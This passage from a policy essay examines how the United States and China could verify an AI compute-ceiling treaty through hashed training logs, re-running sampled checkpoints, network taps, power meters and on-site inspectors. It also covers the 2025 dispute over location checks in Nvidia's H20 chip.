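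This approach will work only for a limited time, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and a run of a size that seemed harmless one year may not be harmless the next. It could also detect a run too late. Daley writes that detecting a run after the laboratory has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". An analyst who finds a new 700-megawatt site during construction may have a year to ask about it, but working out from purchase records that 50,000 chips went missing may take until after the model has been trained.

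Better monitoring could also make an agreement harder to reach. Daley notes that AI can extract more information from satellite images, power data and purchase records, including military and commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty. Beijing might respond by publishing less, which would increase Washington's uncertainty and lead it to ask for more information. China's 2023 restrictions on foreign access to its databases seem to have followed this pattern, although nobody had proposed a treaty.

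Baker (2023) was more optimistic after reviewing three kinds of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He concluded that, with enough preparation, governments could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI to a level they had managed before. Chinese and Western researchers have begun some of that preparation together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both sides, argues that verification could expand what the two countries can cooperate on.

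The United States and China could start by testing how accurately each can estimate the other's training compute from outside. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its underground nuclear tests to compare methods for estimating the size of an explosion. Similarly, each country could train a harmless model at a site of its choice, let the other estimate the compute used, and then reveal the true figure. If American analysts were wrong by a factor of ten, the US government would know not to rely on their estimates. If they were nearly right, the Chinese government would know that it could hide little of its training compute.

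## Verification devices in chips and data centres

A measuring device inside the Hangzhou data centre could give American officials more information than any satellite. Engineers also hope to build devices that prove a laboratory kept to the compute ceiling while revealing almost nothing else about its work. Beijing could then keep its models and data secret, and Washington would not have to take Beijing's word, which would greatly ease the trade-off between transparency and security. Much of the mathematics is decades old and works well. The hardware is harder, because each government would have to rely on equipment that it suspects the other of rigging.

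### From a fingerprint to a pass or fail

The basic tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one digit in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. If a laboratory gives inspectors the hash of its training log, which cryptographers call a commitment, it can't secretly edit the log later, because the new version would no longer match the hash.

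The laboratory in Hangzhou would regularly save a checkpoint, a complete copy of the partly trained model, and record which data the model was trained on between checkpoints. It would then hash these files and send the inspectors only the hashes. *SciCheck* (2026), a design for checking scientists' training runs, combines all the hashes from one pass through the data into a single string, so the inspectors have very little to store.

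The inspectors would then pick some segments of the run at random. They have to do this after the laboratory has sent its hashes. Otherwise the laboratory could prepare only the segments it expected them to check. Two governments that distrust each other can generate a random number together. Each picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin flip of this kind in its design for a monitoring device.

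Next, the laboratory would bring the chosen checkpoints and data to a separate building with computers that both governments had checked. These computers would confirm that the files matched the hashes, load the first checkpoint, repeat the training steps and compare the result with the second checkpoint. The two would rarely match perfectly, because chips add long lists of numbers in varying orders and round them differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar design for companies that rent AI services. It requires the recorded files to match exactly but lets the recomputed numbers differ slightly. If every segment passed, the only information to leave the building would be the word "pass".

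Baker and colleagues explain how two rivals could share such a building. The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the answer they produce. The inspected side controls the room, blocks radio signals and checks that nobody carries out a storage device, which assures it that no other information leaves.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA applied the same idea to nuclear inspections, working on instruments that would measure the plutonium in a closed container and show only a red or green light. They made a lot of technical progress but never used the instruments under an agreement. Inspectors had to trust that the green light came from a real measurement, and the host country had to trust that the instruments kept no record of what they had measured.

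### What random checks can and can't catch

The formula for informants also gives the chance that random checks find at least one false record, if *p* is the share of records that are falsified and *n* is the number of checks. Here, though, inspectors can choose *n*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a data centre that misreported 0.1% of its records, whatever its size. The method's main attraction is that it doesn't rely on informants, since few engineers in China would dare to talk.

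Random checks are much less effective when only one part of a record is false. A laboratory that joined the records of two different training runs would have to falsify only the point where they were joined, and inspectors would probably miss it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests of every segment that need little computation, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters.

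Re-running segments also doesn't show whether the chips did anything else. To find out, inspectors have to account for the site's whole capacity. A data centre with 50,000 H200s provides 1.2 million chip-hours a day, and a run at the ceiling needs about 69 million. If the inspectors could explain all but 5% of those daily hours, the laboratory would have 60,000 unexplained chip-hours a day and need more than three years to reach the ceiling in secret. An error of 5% would therefore be tolerable at one site. But 20 such sites could reach the ceiling in about two months by pooling their unexplained hours, so inspectors would need better measurements or a way to detect data passing between sites.

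A power meter can't provide this accounting alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that even if nobody can forge the meter's readings, the operator can change how much computation a given amount of electricity produces by adjusting the chips' clock speed, number formats and idle time. The meter also can't confirm that the declared work took place, so designers combine it with re-running.

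### Six layers and a neutral data centre

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Any one of them could in principle verify an agreement if it were fully built, and the others would detect violations it missed.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it was in 2025, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
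| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips or servers | Can be added to existing sites, but nobody has solved how to analyse the data fully |
| Analogue sensors | Devices measure power use, and a trusted site re-runs part of the declared work | Can be added to existing sites, but the methods are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in protected meetings | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
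| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the other side | Already in use, with uncertain results |

The three verification layers that could start soonest are poorly suited to China because they depend heavily on people disclosing information or on spying, both of which Chinese information control is designed to stop. The three that depend least on people taking personal risks still need a lot of research.

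The technical layers could also be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with flawed security features would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid that expense because engineers can attach them to chips already in use, but precise monitoring might require one device per chip, or millions of devices. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

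*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, builds its plan around the neutral data centre. It offers two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that lets a program work on data its owner keeps secret and then signs a statement of what it ran. The other leaves the AI chips alone and adds new network hardware to hash all traffic passing through. Because the two methods rely on different equipment, governments could use both at once.

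According to the Oxford report, nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but five years of serious effort would make it possible. Network devices might take only several months to design and install, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach enough data centres. The cost of the network method is still unknown. The plan allows for two difficulties, that developers can spread training across many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work, but it assumes that governments want it to succeed. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious in 2024, writing that the vast majority of the mechanisms they examined needed years of research. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated cryptographic proof of training as requiring research and development.

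*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a complete system, suggests that governments and companies would accept equipment costing less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 50,000 chips at $30,000 each, that means less than $150 million, and ideally less than $15 million. Verification could also slow training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites a system that records and re-runs parts of fine-tuning (the extra training that adapts a finished model), which adds 11–36% to the work. If a full training run slowed by as much, one that normally takes 58 days would take 64 to 79. Nobody has measured the slowdown for a run near the ceiling.

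It is also unclear where to put the neutral data centre. If it were in Switzerland, the laboratory would have to send its checkpoints abroad, which Beijing's draft export controls might forbid and its secrecy officials would certainly scrutinise. The working draft avoids this by checking confidential data at the monitored site, so that the data never leaves, even in encrypted form. That would suit Chinese law better, but American inspectors would then depend on computers in a building guarded by Chinese personnel.

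### When the state can compel everyone involved

Most commercial security depends on at least one party being honest. A bank that rents computers from Alibaba may guard against hackers and even some of Alibaba's employees, but it trusts the company and the maker of the chips. Verification of an AI treaty could not depend on this, because the government being checked might be able to give orders to the operator, the chip maker and the staff.

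China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, is the usual evidence that the Chinese state can compel organisations and citizens to help its intelligence agencies. Article 7 requires them to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies call on them for that help, though translators disagree about whether the verb means "request" or "demand". Anyone who obstructs the agencies can face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

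Lawyers have argued about these articles since Washington began citing them against Huawei. The Chinese firm Zhong Lun wrote an opinion for Huawei saying that Chinese law did not authorise the government to make manufacturers plant backdoors (hidden means of access) in their equipment. The firm could point to Article 8, which tells the agencies to respect people's lawful rights. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that the text mattered less than whether a company could refuse, and that no Chinese court would protect one that did. Whether the law applies abroad is also disputed. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that it could apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which would matter for rented data centres in Malaysia. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that year that China had not asked and would not ask its companies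 to spy on other countries.

Clarke has the better argument when it comes to an AI treaty. Apple fought the FBI in open court in 2016 over an order to help unlock an iPhone, and it is hard to imagine Alibaba doing the same to the MSS. The articles are also much less unusual than American politicians suggest. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help American intelligence agencies under Section 702, a surveillance law. It now covers service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which could include data centres.

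Security features inside chips are the layer most exposed to such government orders. A chip signs its reports with a secret key, and in most designs the chip's maker controls the system that certifies those keys. If a government could compel the maker to misuse that system, a chip could sign a report of work it never did. Under these terms, neither the United States nor China would accept reports signed by chips from the other country's companies, such as Nvidia or Huawei.

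*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes the worst case, in which each government colludes with all its domestic companies. The country being inspected wants to hide a violation, and its inspectors want to steal models and data. A system that could prevent both would work regardless of how Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law is interpreted.

### Equipment that neither side trusts

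Both governments have good historical reasons for this pessimism. In the 1980s the United States discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the concrete of its new embassy in Moscow. It eventually replaced the top floors using American workers and materials. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. More than 100 governments, though never China's, bought the company's machines, and the CIA could read much of what they sent.

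One proposed answer is joint manufacture, in which engineers from both countries would agree on a simple design, publish it and watch each other build it. According to the Oxford report, monitoring devices don't need the most advanced chips, so an older factory could make them while both sides watched. Making AI chips this way would be far harder, because their designs are commercial secrets and nobody can check a finished chip completely without destroying it.

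Governments could also take apart a random selection of the devices. Suppose the Americans deliver 1,000 network taps of the same design and the Chinese choose 100 to dismantle. If 50 contained something extra, the chance of finding at least one would be above 99%. If only one did, the chance would be 10%. Random selection therefore guards well against widespread tampering, but it would probably miss a single bad device, so the system must be able to tolerate one.

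Cankaya and colleagues try to meet that condition with a design that has no processor both sides must trust. All traffic in and out of a data centre passes through a gateway that hashes it, and glass splitters send each side a copy of the light in the cable. American equipment can confirm that the hashes are correct, and Chinese equipment can confirm that the Americans receive only hashes. Each government needs to trust only its own chips and the physics of the splitters. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

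The gateway's main weakness is the traffic it has to let through. A data centre that serves customers sends out huge numbers of chatbot answers, and an operator could hide data in small choices of wording. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips working at full capacity and the operator controlling every answer, about 40 million bits could leak each second. At that rate, the operator could send out a two-terabyte model in less than five days. Re-running the answers exactly would greatly reduce the leak, and engineers are getting better at doing this. The gateway also can't detect work whose results stay in the building or leave by another route.

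The designers therefore still need people on site. The working draft calls for cameras, sensors, a guarded perimeter and perhaps vetted guards of different nationalities. Seals that show whether somebody has opened a device would help, but the draft does not rely on them alone, because a capable state can practise on copies in private. Inspectors would have to be present from installation onward, since an official who controlled the building unsupervised for a week could undermine all later checks.

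Beijing could still expel the inspectors and disconnect the devices, but Washington would know at once because the hashes would stop arriving. As in the audit dispute, a treaty could treat this as a violation without proof of what the chips did next. However, equipment can also fail by accident. If each of 100 data centres lost its connection one day in a hundred, an average of one would be offline each day. The two governments would have to agree in advance how quickly the host must repair a fault and what inspectors may examine if it doesn't.

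These devices would mostly assist inspectors rather than replace them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include monitoring devices on or beside the chips, and three include re-running declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be able to control a monitored site even if the devices work less well than hoped, because inspectors can insist that the power be switched off. Scher and colleagues include this fallback in their draft treaty. Neither the devices nor a power shutdown can control chips that inspectors don't know about, so chip accounting is still needed.

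### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the American government barred exports of its better ones there. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20 too, and in July it agreed to allow them again. Members of Congress were meanwhile trying to stop chip smuggling. In May Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. Sellers would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Bill Foster, a physicist in the House of Representatives who supported the idea, also wanted chips that would not start up without a licence. On 23 July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks.

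In a simple location check, a server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. Scher and Thiergart point out that the method also depends on protecting the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply. If somebody extracted the key, another machine could answer from the right place.

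On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents. In its notice, the CAC cited the demands in Congress for chip tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The CAC published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued that no chip should have a kill switch, because hackers would find it. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the authorities that the American government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. Nvidia was therefore using the same argument to resist pressure from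 both Beijing and Congress.

Bloomberg then reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, particularly for government work. Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. They were unrelated to the chips' design, but that probably did not reassure Chinese security officials. In September the CAC told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, according to the *Financial Times*.

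In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install, and Trump announced that the company could sell the much stronger H200 to China. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers were refusing to let the H200 in, and later that month that Beijing had approved purchases by several large companies. Beijing was evidently willing to set aside its concern about backdoors when it wanted the chips. It may also have used the accusation to help Huawei, which would gain if Chinese companies stopped buying from Nvidia.

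The concern may still be sincere. Chinese officials had read American proposals to track chips in China and perhaps disable them, and concluded that American chips might do both. Cotton sees a location check as a way to enforce the rules, while the CAC sees it as a foreign government's sensor inside a Chinese data centre. The US government would probably react the same way to a Chinese chip that reported its location from Virginia.

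A treaty device would differ from the export checks because it would apply to both countries, report only what both had agreed to share and check compliance with a limit that China had accepted. But it might use much of the same technology, and Beijing would worry that Washington could later use it to enforce chip controls. The more Washington relies on location checks to enforce its own restrictions, the harder it will be to persuade Beijing that a similar device is neutral. The dispute also makes features inside Nvidia's chips less useful for verification, because it gives Chinese laboratories another reason to buy from Huawei. Taps and sensors outside the chips would work with either company's products.

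Re-running the work is more complicated because American inspectors would not trust a Huawei chip to check a model trained on Huawei chips. Baker and colleagues suggest having the laboratory convert its code to run on the inspectors' own hardware. Inspectors could avoid the conversion by fully simulating the chip on other machines, but one interviewee estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation, so they could do it only for tiny samples.

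### Joint research and the first tests

In their paper of 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve Chinese and Western researchers, first turn broad aims into checkable claims. An example would be "this data centre trained no model above the ceiling", rather than "our AI is safe". They then discuss three complementary approaches: oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and audits fit most naturally under oversight, hashes and re-running under proof, and taps or chip features under infrastructure.

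The paper says that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. It also treats mutually trusted research as a separate subject, which is sensible because a device designed entirely in California would face the same suspicion in China as the H20. Chinese engineers would have less reason to suspect a device they had helped design. Either side could still learn secrets from joint work or slip a weakness into the shared design, so both would need to test the result separately. The involvement of officials matters at least as much in China, where a researcher who discussed data-centre security with foreigners without permission could get into serious trouble.

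Most testing so far has taken place in the West. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met in the United States to compare methods. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary, reports that confidential computing usually could not yet handle large-scale training or the largest models, and gave limited protection against someone with physical access to the machine. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics to show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, had been many orders of magnitude slower than the computation, though the gap was closing. One researcher presented a prototype that re-ran a model's answers despite small differences between chips. The organisers concluded that many approaches were not ready to deploy at scale. Most of the progress concerned finished models answering questions. The organisers listed proof of how much compute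 went into training, which a compute ceiling would require, as a direction for future research.

Two companies have since described larger trials in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was building a pilot that combined network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing was operating a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tried to defeat the monitoring and had the right to publish both its failures and its successes. The tests are useful, but a rack holds dozens of chips at most, and a run near the ceiling needs thousands. The attackers were also working for a Western government. Beijing would want its own experts to try to break such equipment before allowing it into Chinese data centres, and Washington would want the same for any device China had helped build.
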